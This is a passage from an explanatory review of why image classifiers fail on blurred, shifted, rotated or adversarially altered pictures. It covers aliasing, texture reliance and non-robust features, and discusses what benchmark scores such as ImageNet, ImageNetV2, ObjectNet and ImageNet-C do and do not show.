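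However, the researchers didn't weaken texture and shape equally. By their measurements, the smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while the fine shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. Shuffling also adds false edges where the squares meet. The experiment is good evidence that texture alone wasn't enough for these networks, but it doesn't reliably show which cue mattered more.

*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) helps to reconcile the results. It points out that a picture with conflicting cues shows which cue a network follows when they disagree, which can differ from how much the network depends on each cue in ordinary recognition. Both sets of experiments are consistent with a narrower claim, that older networks depended heavily on small-scale detail, whether surface patterns or small parts of objects.

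Blur removes fine detail first, so dependence on small details would help to explain errors on blurred pictures. However, training a network to prefer shape did not protect it from blur. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. Training on these pictures raised ResNet-50's share of shape answers from 22% to 81%, but its error score on a standard test of defocus blur also rose, from 74.7 to 88.8 (lower is better). The researchers suggest that the network had come to rely on the sharp edges in the repainted pictures. A network trained on both the repainted pictures and the original photographs scored 69.6, better than networks trained on either set alone.

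### Networks that sample too coarsely

A network shrinks its maps as it processes a picture, often by keeping only every second value in each direction. If a map contains fine detail, the result depends on which values are kept, an effect called aliasing. According to the sampling theorem, samples preserve all the information in a signal only if they are taken at least twice as often as the signal's fastest wave repeats. Azulay and Weiss argue that convolutional networks do not meet this condition.

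This example is adapted from their paper. A filter outputs a row of numbers, with a 1 where it has found part of an object. The picture then shifts by one pixel. The network keeps the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers and adds them up.

| Step | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Filter output | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Keep every second number | 0, 0, 0, 0 (sum 0) | 0, 1, 0, 0 (sum 1) |
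| Blur the filter output first | 0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0 | 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0 |
| Then keep every second number | 0, 4, 4, 0 (sum 8) | 1, 6, 1, 0 (sum 8) |
| Subtract 5 and set negatives to zero | 0, 0, 0, 0 (sum 0) | 0, 1, 0, 0 (sum 1) |

Without blurring, the network misses the part before the shift and finds it afterwards. Blurring first makes the two sums equal, but the last row shows that the network's next nonlinear step can make them differ again, so blurring is not a complete solution. (The paper prints 6 instead of 1 in the last row, which doesn't affect the argument.) Pooling has a similar problem. If the program keeps the larger number in each pair, 0, 1, 1, 0 becomes 1, 1, but the same sequence shifted one place, 1, 1, 0, 0, becomes 1, 0.

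The effect can build up over many layers. InceptionResNetV2, one of the networks in the study, shrinks its maps by a total factor of 60 in each direction, so only one in 3,600 (60²) possible shifts would be certain to leave its output unchanged. When Azulay and Weiss trained classifiers on the values in a network's early layers, a one-pixel shift changed the label less than 5% of the time. The label changed more often when they used deeper layers.

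The paper's most quoted figure, a 30% chance that a one-pixel shift changes the label, comes from pictures that were shrunk and placed on a black background. With ordinary crops of photographs, the chance was between 5% and 14% for the VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet models. These figures include changes from one wrong label to another, so they don't measure lost accuracy.

The best evidence for aliasing comes from a network that never skips values. Azulay and Weiss trained one on CIFAR-10, and one-pixel shifts never changed its labels. Its accuracy was about 80%, similar to a comparable network that skipped values. Running such a network on large photographs would take too much computing power.

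Aliasing alone does not explain why labels were so stable for typical photographs, because the network skips values in every picture. Azulay and Weiss therefore combine it with the first explanation and argue that the design makes a network sensitive to shifts, while training reduces this sensitivity only for pictures like those in the training set. Networks with added blurring still changed their label about 15% of the time when the picture was an unfamiliar size.

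Much larger training sets did not reliably solve the problem in a 2024 comparison, although the models also differed in design and training method. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) tested 1,000 ImageNet pictures by moving the crop by one pixel, as if the camera had turned slightly. Some one-pixel shift changed the label for 13.6% of pictures with ResNet-50, 14.6% with OpenCLIP, which had trained on about two billion pictures with captions, and 6.6% with DINOv2, another model with a very large training set. The paper's headline figure of about 40% comes from a much stricter test, which measured how often a shift changed which of 1,300 pictures of the same class was the most similar.

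### Useful patterns that people overlook

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many adversarial examples exploit patterns that help classify pictures but that people don't use. The explanations so far instead treat the network's errors as faults in its data or design.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero after someone makes the most harmful permitted change to each picture. Suppose a faint pattern has an average of 0.3, and small changes to the pixels can lower it by 0.5. The pattern helps to classify unaltered pictures, but after the changes its average is −0.2, so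 it tends to indicate the wrong class. Ordinary training uses only unaltered pictures, so it rewards a network for relying on such patterns.

To test whether these patterns exist, the team made small adversarial changes to CIFAR-10 training pictures until a network gave each one a new label, then stored the picture under that label. A person would see a dog labelled "cat", for example. The researchers trained a new network from scratch on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. They repeated the experiment on a reduced version of ImageNet.

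| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The most striking result is in the last row, where a fixed rule might label every dog a "cat". A network that learned from those labels what dogs look like would call ordinary dogs cats. It could classify ordinary pictures correctly only by using patterns in the small changes, so those patterns must also occur in ordinary pictures. This could also explain why adversarial examples made for one network often work on another, as Szegedy and colleagues had found. If both networks have learned the same patterns, the same change will mislead both.

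Wallace objected that the first network had trained on correct labels, so its knowledge could have passed to the second through the altered pictures. Ilyas and colleagues agreed but replied that only fragile patterns could have carried that knowledge, which was their point.

Nakkiran limited the claim more seriously by making adversarial examples that did not work on other networks and could not teach a new network to classify ordinary pictures. Some adversarial examples therefore seem to be plain errors, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that there may be other causes. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes superposition as one such cause. This is the idea that a network stores more features than it has units, so the features overlap and can interfere with each other.

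People may perceive these patterns to some degree. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), by the philosopher Cameron Buckner, describes an experiment by Zhou and Firestone in which participants looked at adversarial pictures and chose the label they thought a computer would give. For most of the pictures, they did much better than chance. In another experiment, Elsayed and colleagues altered pictures in ways that misled people who saw them only briefly.

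These results weaken the claim that the patterns mean nothing to people, but they don't show that people and networks see images the same way. People can guess how a computer would label an image without making the same mistake, just as they can see that a cloud looks like a dog without believing it is one. The result of the second experiment also depended on the time limit, whereas a network makes the same error however long it runs.

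Buckner suggests that some of the patterns could be artefacts, which arise from an interaction between the world and the instrument measuring it. For example, the pitch of a train's horn seems to drop as the train passes, although the horn doesn't change. This Doppler effect can mislead a listener, but someone who understands it can use it to work out the train's speed. Similarly, a network's patterns might be reliable in ordinary pictures but misleading in altered ones. If so, it would be too simple to call them mistakes, or to trust them without knowing where they come from.

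This is only a possibility, and Buckner admits that an artefact is hard to define, since the same pattern can be useful for one purpose and harmful for another. One proposed check is to apply many different methods to the same data, because a pattern that all of them detect is less likely to be an artefact. Adversarial examples that work across different networks don't clearly pass this check, because most of those networks were convolutional and could share the same artefacts.

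### A theorem about all possible images

Szegedy and colleagues guessed in 2013 that adversarial examples might lie near virtually every test image. In *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, Dai and Gifford (2021) proved a related statement about every possible classifier.

Dai and Gifford consider all images of n by n pixels whose values have a fixed number of bits, and any classifier that gives each image a label. They call a class "interesting" if it contains at least one image but no more than half of all possible images. At most one class can be larger than that. They prove that, for any c above zero, less than a 2e^(−2c²) share of the images in any interesting class keep their label under every possible change of up to cn + 2 pixels.

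For 32 by 32 images and c = 1.5, this means that more than 97.7% of the images in the class can be given a different label by changing at most 50 of their 1,024 pixels. At 224 by 224 pixels, the same share can be relabelled by changing at most 338 pixels, or 0.7% of the picture. The main theorem extends this to other measures of the size of a change. With h colour values per pixel, the same bound holds for changes of size (2 + c√h × n)^(1/max(p, 1)) in the p-norm, which is the pth root of the sum of the pth powers of the changes. For p = 0, the measure counts the changed values.

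A simple classifier shows where the number n comes from. Suppose every pixel is black or white, and the classifier labels a 32 by 32 image "bright" if at least 512 of its 1,024 pixels are white and "dark" otherwise. Across all possible images, most of which look like random static, the number of white pixels averages 512 with a standard deviation of 16, so about 95% of images are within 32 pixels of the dividing line. Changing about 32 pixels, which is n, is therefore enough to change the label of nearly any image.

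The same example shows why the theorem proves little about photographs. A picture of the night sky with 50 white pixels is also "dark", but making it "bright" would take 462 changes. The theorem gives equal weight to every possible grid of pixels, and photographs are such a small share of these grids that every photograph in a class could be among the 2.3% that are hard to change.

It also doesn't explain the one-pixel results. For a 32 by 32 image, the limit of 2e^(−2c²) falls below 100% only when c is above 0.59, or about 21 pixels.

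The theorem also applies to people. Dai and Gifford imagine a person who labels every image on a screen and keeps a record so that the answers stay consistent. If the person leaves all the static unlabelled, a small change can turn most of the labelled images into unlabelled ones. Some small changes should alter the label. For example, drawing the outline of a parachute on a picture changes few pixels but adds an object that anyone can see. A good classifier should respond to the same small changes as a person does, but the theorem does not explain why networks respond to different ones.

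### Which explanation fits which failure

| Explanation | Blur | One changed pixel | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps in the training photographs | Strong evidence | Weak evidence | Strong evidence for unusual poses |
| Reliance on texture or small parts | Plausible, with mixed evidence | Plausible but untested | Incomplete |
| Aliasing | Unlikely | Untested | Good evidence for small shifts |
| Useful patterns that people overlook | Untested | Some indirect evidence | Evidence against |
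| Geometry of all possible images | Does not apply | Does not apply below about 21 pixels | Does not apply |

The effect of blur has the clearest explanation. Retraining on blurred photographs recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the network could learn to recognise blurred objects without a change to its design. Aliasing is an unlikely cause, because blurring removes some of the fine detail that produces it.

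Errors on rotated pictures probably have several causes. Turning a flat picture by a few degrees moves its details relative to the points the network samples, as a shift does, so aliasing may contribute. An overturned bus also shows surfaces that are rare in the training photographs, and finer sampling would not solve that. Fragile patterns of the kind Ilyas and colleagues studied can't be the main cause. Training a network to resist small changes in pixel values should discourage it from using such patterns, but when Engstrom and colleagues tried this, it did little to prevent errors on rotated pictures.

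The one-pixel errors remain the least well explained. Ordinary training pictures don't have a bright dot in exactly the wrong place, but that gap doesn't explain why a few dots change the label and most don't. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, found that when a search changes only a few pixels, their positions tend to match meaningful features of the picture. This suggests that the changes interfere with something the network uses to recognise the object. But the match was qualitative, and the searches could change more than one pixel. The finding doesn't explain why altering one pixel changes a network's label for a particular horse to "frog" but doesn't change the label for another horse.

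## From 2019: What a high test score does and does not show

The networks that made these errors had scored well on held-out test images. One possible conclusion is that the scores lacked internal validity, meaning they were poor evidence even about images like those tested. The strongest argument for this is based on how little the pictures changed. Altering one pixel in a photograph of a horse leaves the picture almost the same, and a slightly blurred photograph still shows the same object. If the classifier's label changes anyway, the argument goes, its correct answer on the original can't have shown that it recognised the horse. A score based on thousands of such answers would then not show what people took it to show.

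The argument points to a real problem, but "internal validity" is probably the wrong name for it.

### Three kinds of validity

Social scientists use these terms to judge experiments and tests. Suppose a school offers a new reading course, and the pupils who take it do better on a vocabulary test. Internal validity concerns whether the course caused the difference, which is doubtful if the keenest pupils chose to take it. External validity concerns whether the course would also work in other schools. Construct validity concerns whether a vocabulary test measures reading ability. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) uses the terms this way for experiments that give AI assistance to some people and not others.

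Construct validity comes from psychological testing, where researchers wanted to measure things they could not observe directly, such as personality. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) credits the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl with formalising it.

An ordinary test of an image classifier has no treatment or control group, so internal validity needs a different meaning. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) draws on 107 survey papers about evaluation in machine learning. It separates a task, such as image classification, from a learning problem, which is one dataset with one way of scoring, such as ImageNet with top-1 accuracy. It uses internal validity to cover faults within a single learning problem, and external validity to cover the connection between that problem and the broader task or other datasets.

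Internal faults in this sense include wrong labels, too few test images and test images that also appear in the training set. About 10% of the test images in CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, had duplicates among the training images, and removing them lowered performance by up to 14% in relative terms. Liao and colleagues also list badly measured human performance, and by that standard the 2015 claim of human-level accuracy had an internal fault because it relied on a single volunteer. The five people Shankar and colleagues later tested had error rates from 2.7% to 8.1%.

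*The Gold in Bias* (2026) defines internal validity more loosely, including data quality and "algorithmic accuracy", and almost any error could fall under the second. The narrower definition is more useful here because it distinguishes a faulty measurement from a sound measurement of something too limited.

### Where the three failures belong

Liao and colleagues classify sets of corrupted images under external validity, along with changes of pose and lighting. This is clearly right for the overturned school bus, since ImageNet has few views like it. It is a little less clear for blur, because ImageNet contains some blurred photographs and a score on it already reflects mild blur at the rate it occurs there. But a test in which every picture is blurred is a different learning problem.

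The one-pixel change is the hardest to place. The altered picture isn't in the test set, but 1,023 of its 1,024 pixels are. It helps to write down what a test score estimates, as Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) do in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* Call the source of the images D. The quantity of interest is

L_D = the probability that the classifier mislabels an image drawn at random from D

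Nobody can compute this exactly, so researchers draw a test set S and use

L_S = the number of mislabelled images in S, divided by the number of images in S

With 10,000 independently drawn images, the test error L_S will be within about one percentage point of the true error L_D 95% of the time. Random draws from D will hardly ever produce a horse with a bright dot in exactly the wrong place, so errors on such pictures barely affect L_D. L_S can therefore be an accurate estimate of L_D even if the classifier mislabels a slightly altered version of every test image.

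One of the networks from the 2017 experiment, Network in Network, was 87.70% accurate on CIFAR-10. For 35.2% of the correctly labelled test pictures it tried, the search found a one-pixel change that made the network mislabel the picture. The network therefore labels at most about 57% of pictures (0.877 × 0.648) correctly both unaltered and after every possible one-pixel change. This is consistent with the 87.70% score, which is an average over unaltered pictures and doesn't measure the worst case over small changes to them.

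It is a mistake to read 87.70% as the share of pictures in which the network recognises the object. A person who recognises a horse would still do so after a dot appears in the sky, but changing one pixel can change the network's label. The critic has good grounds to doubt that labelling photographs well shows an ability to recognise objects, which is a question of construct validity. The network that told stars from moons by their position also had a sound score, but it had not learned the shapes.

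### Averages and worst cases

Defenders of test scores can rightly reply that average accuracy was never a guarantee about the worst case, but this doesn't help anyone who had used the scores as evidence of human-like vision. Lohn makes a related point about deliberate attacks, which he treats as partly separate from certifying that a system is safe. Anyone who knows cars can drain the brake fluid from one, but people don't call cars brittle for that reason.

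Averages and worst cases are also more closely connected than the reply suggests. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that adversarial examples and errors on randomly noisy images are two forms of the same phenomenon. A simplified case shows how they could be. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Adding normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each value moves the picture a Euclidean distance of about √150,528 × σ, or 388σ. Suppose a flat boundary separates correctly labelled pictures from mislabelled ones, and the noise carries the picture across it 1% of the time. The boundary is then 2.33σ from the original picture. The nearest error is therefore about 167 times closer to the original than a typical noisy picture is, even though the network labels 99% of noisy pictures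 correctly.

The calculation shows that a classifier with a low average error rate can still misclassify an image very close to one it classifies correctly, so finding such an error doesn't necessarily mean that the average was measured badly. It doesn't explain why changing a single pixel can be enough, because real boundaries aren't flat and the change it considers is spread over all the pixels.

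### Errors within the training distribution

The defence so far depends on the mislabelled pictures being unlike anything the classifier would normally receive. In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) searched for errors among pictures that could have come from the training set. They made about half a million pictures of 3D models in 11 categories, all with the same plain surface and background, using random camera and light settings. Because they chose the range of every setting, they knew exactly which pictures were possible.

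The researchers trained seven networks and tested them on new pictures from the same ranges of settings. Then, starting from correctly labelled pictures, they used an evolutionary search to look for nearby settings, still within those ranges, that caused an error. The last two columns give the share of starting pictures for which the search succeeded.

| Network | Accuracy on ordinary test pictures | Error found by moving the camera | Error found by changing the lights |
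|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% | 42% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 36% |
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 40% |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% | 25% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 58% | 85% | 65% |
| DeiT, another transformer | 63% | 85% | 51% |
| DeiT, distilled version | 64% | 86% | 55% |

The camera settings that misled ResNet18 differed from the starting settings by an average of only 1.83% of the full range. The third and fourth networks are designed to prevent the errors that aliasing causes when an image shifts slightly. They were harder to mislead than the plain ResNet18, but moving the camera in three dimensions still misled them easily.

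These results are weaker evidence about high scores than they may appear, because none of the scores was high. The networks mislabelled between 18% and 42% of ordinary test pictures, and the errors were scattered over the whole range of settings. If a network mislabels a quarter of all pictures, finding an error close by is not very surprising. The networks with the lowest accuracy were the easiest to mislead, which suggests that the search was partly measuring ordinary error again.

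In a simpler experiment in the same paper, each example was a list of 20, 100 or 500 random numbers, all between −10 and 10 for one class and all between 20 and 40 for the other. Madan and colleagues searched for errors only in networks that classified more than 99% of new examples correctly. Unless the training set was extremely large, the search could find an error near almost every correctly classified example while keeping every number within the range for its class.

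A classifier can therefore score almost perfectly and still make errors close to everything it was tested on, even when the test and training data match exactly. The errors were near the edge of a class, where random samples rarely fall. In the first class, for example, a list of 20 numbers that are all above 9 is possible, but its probability is (1/20)²⁰, or about 1 in 10²⁶, so no realistic test set would contain one. More training data eventually helped, but lists of 100 numbers required almost 100 times as much as lists of 20, and for lists of 500, even 10 million examples were not enough.

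### New photographs chosen in the old way

If the test scores themselves were seriously flawed, the most likely cause was reuse of the test images. Researchers had compared their networks on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images for about a decade, and might have kept whatever happened to work on those images. To check, Recht and colleagues built new test sets, repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 images from the same larger collection as before. For the new ImageNet set, called ImageNetV2, they took 10,000 images uploaded to Flickr in a similar period and paid online workers to check them with nearly the same instructions.

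Every network did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. These are some of the ImageNet results, with each network's rank among all those tested:

| Network | Original images | New images | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| Inception-v3 | 78.0% | 66.1% | 23 | 24 |
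| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

A drop of 11 points is far too large to be chance in a sample of 10,000, but reuse of the old test images doesn't explain it well either. Later networks had more opportunity to benefit from those images, so if reuse had caused the drop, their lead over earlier networks should have shrunk on the new ones. It grew slightly instead. On ImageNet, the new accuracy was close to 1.11 × the old accuracy − 20.2, so each point gained on the old images corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ones. On CIFAR-10, it corresponded to 1.7. Recht and colleagues admit that reuse could still have inflated every score by the same amount, which their method would not detect.

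They think the new images were slightly harder, and they show how easily that can happen. For each candidate photograph, they recorded what share of the workers had picked it as an example of its class. They then built three test sets from the same pool, all with correct labels:

| How they chose the images | Average share of workers who picked them | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
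| To match the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers picked them | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The most often picked | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The first and last rows differ by 14 points, about the same as the gap between the weakest and strongest convolutional networks that came after AlexNet. A reported accuracy of 80% therefore depends on how obvious the objects in the photographs are, as well as on the network.

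Even the first set may not match the originals as closely as its 0.73 suggests. Most shares were based on only about ten workers each, so chance could shift them noticeably. A photograph that half of all workers would pick has a 17% chance of being picked by at least seven out of ten. The pool contained many photographs that matched their labels poorly, and some could have entered the test set by chance, so part of the drop may come from the matching. The new photographs don't seem to have been harder for people, though. On CIFAR-10, human accuracy was about the same on the original images and on the new ones that the networks found most difficult.

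This mostly supports the internal validity of the old scores. They did not come from exploiting particular test images, and they ranked the networks correctly. But their exact values were poor predictors of accuracy even on other photographs from the same website.

### Household objects in random poses

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) changed the photographs much more in *ObjectNet*. They paid people to photograph things in their homes, and used a phone app to tell each person which room to use, how to turn the object and where to hold the camera. They chose at random from four kinds of room, three viewpoints and 50 rotations, so a chair was as likely to be upside down in a bathroom as upright in a living room. Nearly 6,000 people sent in 95,824 pictures, and the researchers kept 50,000, in 313 classes.

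ImageNet has 113 of those classes too. For these classes, six leading networks from 2012 to 2018 performed 40–45% worse on this test than on ImageNet. The objects were mostly in the centre of the picture with little in front of them, which should have made the test easier.

ObjectNet is better evidence about unusual poses than the 3.09% accuracy on random views of 3D models, because its objects are real and were chosen without first looking for errors. A drop of 40–45% from PNASNet's 82.9% would leave an accuracy of very roughly 40%, which is poor but far above 3%. But the people posing the objects could only match the requested rotation to within about 20 degrees, and ObjectNet has no buses or fire trucks.

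Some of the drop has causes other than pose. In *Contemplating real-world object classification*, Borji (2021) gave networks only the part of each picture that contained the object, and recovered around 10–15% of the lost performance. He also judged that many of the pictures were hard for people. Even with the cropped pictures, the networks did far worse than on ImageNet.

Here too, the networks that were better on ImageNet were better on the new pictures. Miller (2022), in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, made more than 60 comparisons between an original test and a changed one, with over 100,000 models, and found the same pattern in most comparisons. Miller concludes that benchmark results are usually statistically sound but have serious problems with external validity. An engineer can often rely on the ranking to choose between two classifiers, but it is less helpful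 for deciding whether either is good enough. Rankings can also fail when the new task is less like the original. Liao and colleagues cite a study in which higher ImageNet accuracy did not lead to better results on chest X-rays.

### Artificial changes and natural ones

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models to see whether a network's performance on blurred or otherwise altered copies of the old test images predicted its performance on new photographs.

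They first had to separate robustness from accuracy, since a better network usually does better on any set of pictures. They fitted a curve to the results of 78 ordinary models and used it to predict a model's accuracy on the new pictures from its accuracy on the old. Effective robustness is the actual accuracy minus this prediction. If we use the straight line from the ImageNetV2 experiment as an approximation, the predicted accuracy for a model with 80% on ImageNet is 1.11 × 80 − 20.2 = 68.6% on the new images. If the model gets 70%, its effective robustness is 1.4 points.

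Taori and colleagues computed this for ImageNetV2 and for the average over 38 corruptions, including several kinds of blur. The correlation between the two was 0.24, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other (0.24²). The correlation between ImageNetV2 and resistance to small adversarial changes was −0.05. The correlations were low partly because there was little to predict on ImageNetV2, where even the models that stood out, all trained on much more data, were only 1.1 to 2.1 points above the curve. But the researchers reached similar conclusions with other collections of natural images, including ObjectNet.

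Gaussian blur was one of the better individual predictors, but training on blurred pictures gave no substantial benefit on new datasets. The correlation therefore probably doesn't mean that blur itself made those datasets difficult.

Video was a partial exception. The researchers tested models on short runs of nearly identical frames and counted a model as correct only if it got every frame in the run right. Models trained against small adversarial changes did 6.7 points better than predicted on one set of videos and 4.9 on another. But they had lost so much ordinary accuracy that, on average, they still did worse than the models they were based on.

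The blur experiments are still useful, since real cameras do produce blurred pictures. But the results show that a good score on artificially altered pictures does not guarantee good performance on real-world pictures in general.

### Testing outside the training distribution

Lohn proposed a more direct approach in 2020, which is to test a system on the conditions it will meet and weight the results by how often it will meet them. He suggests grading inputs from "in-distribution" to "very far" out of it, and setting a required failure rate for each grade. This invented example uses three grades:

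| Images | Share of all images | Error rate | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training images | 95% | 1% | 0.95% |
| Somewhat different | 4% | 5% | 0.20% |
| Very different | 1% | 40% | 0.40% |

The total error rate is 1.55%, and a quarter of the errors come from the very different images, which make up 1% of all images. An ordinary held-out test would have measured an error rate of 1%. If the very different images became twice as common and the first group shrank by the same amount, the total error rate would rise to 1.94% with no change in the classifier.

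The table is hard to fill in because nobody knows in advance how often a vehicle will meet something strange, and there is no agreed way to measure how far an image is from the training data. Lohn lists several statistical distances but suspects that rough categories may be the best certifiers can manage. Detecting unusual images and refusing to label them only partly solves the problem, since a car without a steering wheel can't hand control to a sleeping passenger.

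Lohn's own experiment is a small step in this direction. He altered 1,000 ImageNet images in ten ways, at ten strengths each, and ran five networks on them. Under Gaussian blur, accuracy fell in a nearly straight line and then levelled off well above chance. Many small patches lowered accuracy more than one large patch of about the same total area, which matters for snow. Lohn says the networks' decline was not so different from people's, but he did not test people on these images.

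### Construct validity since 2025

Recent work on validity mostly concerns language models, whose tests are meant to measure abilities as vague as "reasoning". Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 such tests. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), more than half had a contested definition of what they measured or no definition, and slightly less than half came with no argument or evidence that they measured it. *The Benchmark Trap* concludes that many benchmarks are "largely useless", which goes too far, because a test can measure something well even if its makers never wrote down why.

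*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that the same review found only 16% of the tests used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The brittleness experiments had this weakness too. The 35.2% success rate for one-pixel changes comes from 500 pictures, so chance alone could shift it by about four points either way.

One way to check a test's construct validity is to compare its scores with scores on other tests. They should correlate strongly with scores on tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and weakly with scores on tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both checks to 56 AI benchmarks, including safety tests.

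ImageNet would do very well on the first check. In the comparison by Taori and colleagues, ImageNet accuracy accounted for nearly all of the variation in ordinary models' accuracy on ImageNetV2 and about 95% of it on ObjectNet. The three tests therefore seem to measure largely the same ability. That could be recognising whole objects, but it could also be using fur, wheels and other small details, which would help on all three. Telling which it is requires a test on which the two abilities lead to different answers, such as the cat with an elephant's skin.

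Judging a classifier also requires results for individual pictures. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that developers should routinely publish these, because an average hides them. Two classifiers with 87% accuracy may fail on the same pictures or on very different ones, and one may be right mainly about centred close-ups while the other is also right about objects seen from odd angles.

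## 2019 to 2026: Repairs, larger models and what still fails

Until 2019, most groups that tested classifiers on damaged pictures created their own test images. This made it hard to compare results or to tell whether a researcher had chosen kinds of damage that suited a new method. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced a common test called ImageNet-C, which researchers have since used to evaluate many of the repairs.

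### ImageNet-C and its error score

Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 kinds of corruption to the ImageNet validation photographs. Three are noise, four are blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), four are weather and lighting (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four are digital, such as JPEG compression. Each has five strengths, making 75 versions of each photograph. They discouraged training on these corruptions so that the test would show how well a network handles kinds of damage it was not trained on.

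Fog usually hides more of an object than a change in brightness does, so a plain average of the error rates would mix easy and hard conditions. The corruption error (CE) therefore divides a network's errors by AlexNet's errors on the same pictures:

CE = (sum of the network's error rates at strengths 1 to 5) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates at strengths 1 to 5)

Here is an example with invented error rates for one corruption:

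| | Unaltered | Strength 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum of 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 44% | 64% | 72% | 80% | 88% | 96% | 400 |
| Newer network | 24% | 36% | 48% | 60% | 72% | 84% | 300 |

The newer network's CE is 300/400, or 75%, so it makes three quarters as many errors as AlexNet. Its actual error rate averages 60%. The mean CE over all 15 corruptions is the mCE, which most later papers quote. The defocus scores of 74.7 and 88.8 in Geirhos and colleagues' experiment with repainted photographs are CEs.

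A second score, the relative CE, first subtracts each network's error rate on unaltered pictures. AlexNet's sum becomes 400 − 5 × 44 = 180, and the newer network's becomes 300 − 5 × 24 = 180, so the relative CE is 100%. The newer network is better at every strength, but corruption raises both networks' error rates by the same total number of points.

The real results followed this pattern:

| Network | Error on unaltered images | mCE | Defocus | Frosted glass | Brightness |
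|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 89 | 98 | 68 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 75 | 89 | 57 |

ResNet-50 made 55% as many errors as AlexNet on unaltered photographs but 77% as many on corrupted ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich found negligible progress between the two networks on the relative score. That score is flawed, because a network that got every picture wrong, altered or not, would score a perfect 0. The plain error rates are more useful for choosing a network for a real camera.

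### Training on mixed alterations

Training on one kind of blur had done little for other kinds, so a repair had to work on types of damage that nobody had anticipated. *AugMix* (2019) describes a method that applies randomly chosen alterations to each training picture and blends the results. The method also penalizes the network when its predictions differ between versions of the same picture.

The penalty is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Suppose a network's confidence in "horse" is 0.9 for the original image and 0.7 and 0.2 for two altered versions, with the rest going to "frog". The average is 0.6 for "horse" and 0.4 for "frog". For each of the three images, the program adds up p × ln(p/average) over the labels, where p is the network's confidence in that label. This gives 0.23, 0.02 and 0.33. The penalty is the mean of these, 0.19, and it would be zero if the confidences were the same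 for all three images.

*AugMix* reports the best results of its time on ImageNet-C and similar tests, and confidences that matched accuracy more closely. The method needs extra computing during training, because the network has to process several versions of each picture, but not afterwards. Taori and colleagues compared 204 models and showed that success on artificial corruptions with methods like this one does not guarantee better results on new photographs.

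### Adversarial training

Adversarial training repeats two steps. With the weights fixed, the program searches for the most harmful permitted change δ to a training picture x, often with no pixel value moving by more than ε = 8/255. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered picture. As a formula, training looks for the weights that give the lowest average of

max loss(x + δ), over all δ with L-infinity size at most ε

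The search makes training much slower. With a ten-step search, the program has to run the network forwards and backwards about eleven times for each picture instead of once. Accuracy on unaltered pictures usually falls too. It fell when Engstrom and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network this way, and they found that the training gave almost no protection against rotation.

The benefits can still extend beyond attacks. Hendrycks and Dietterich also made short sequences of nearly identical pictures and counted how often a network's label changed from one frame to the next. A defence called Adversarial Logit Pairing made labels much more stable on these sequences, although attackers had already found a way round it.

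Newer work applies adversarial training to vision-language models. These models usually have an image encoder, often CLIP's, which turns a picture into lists of numbers, and a language model that processes those numbers together with the question. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) tested ways of protecting LLaVA, an open model of this type. Adversarial training of the standard model made it worse on both unaltered and attacked pictures.

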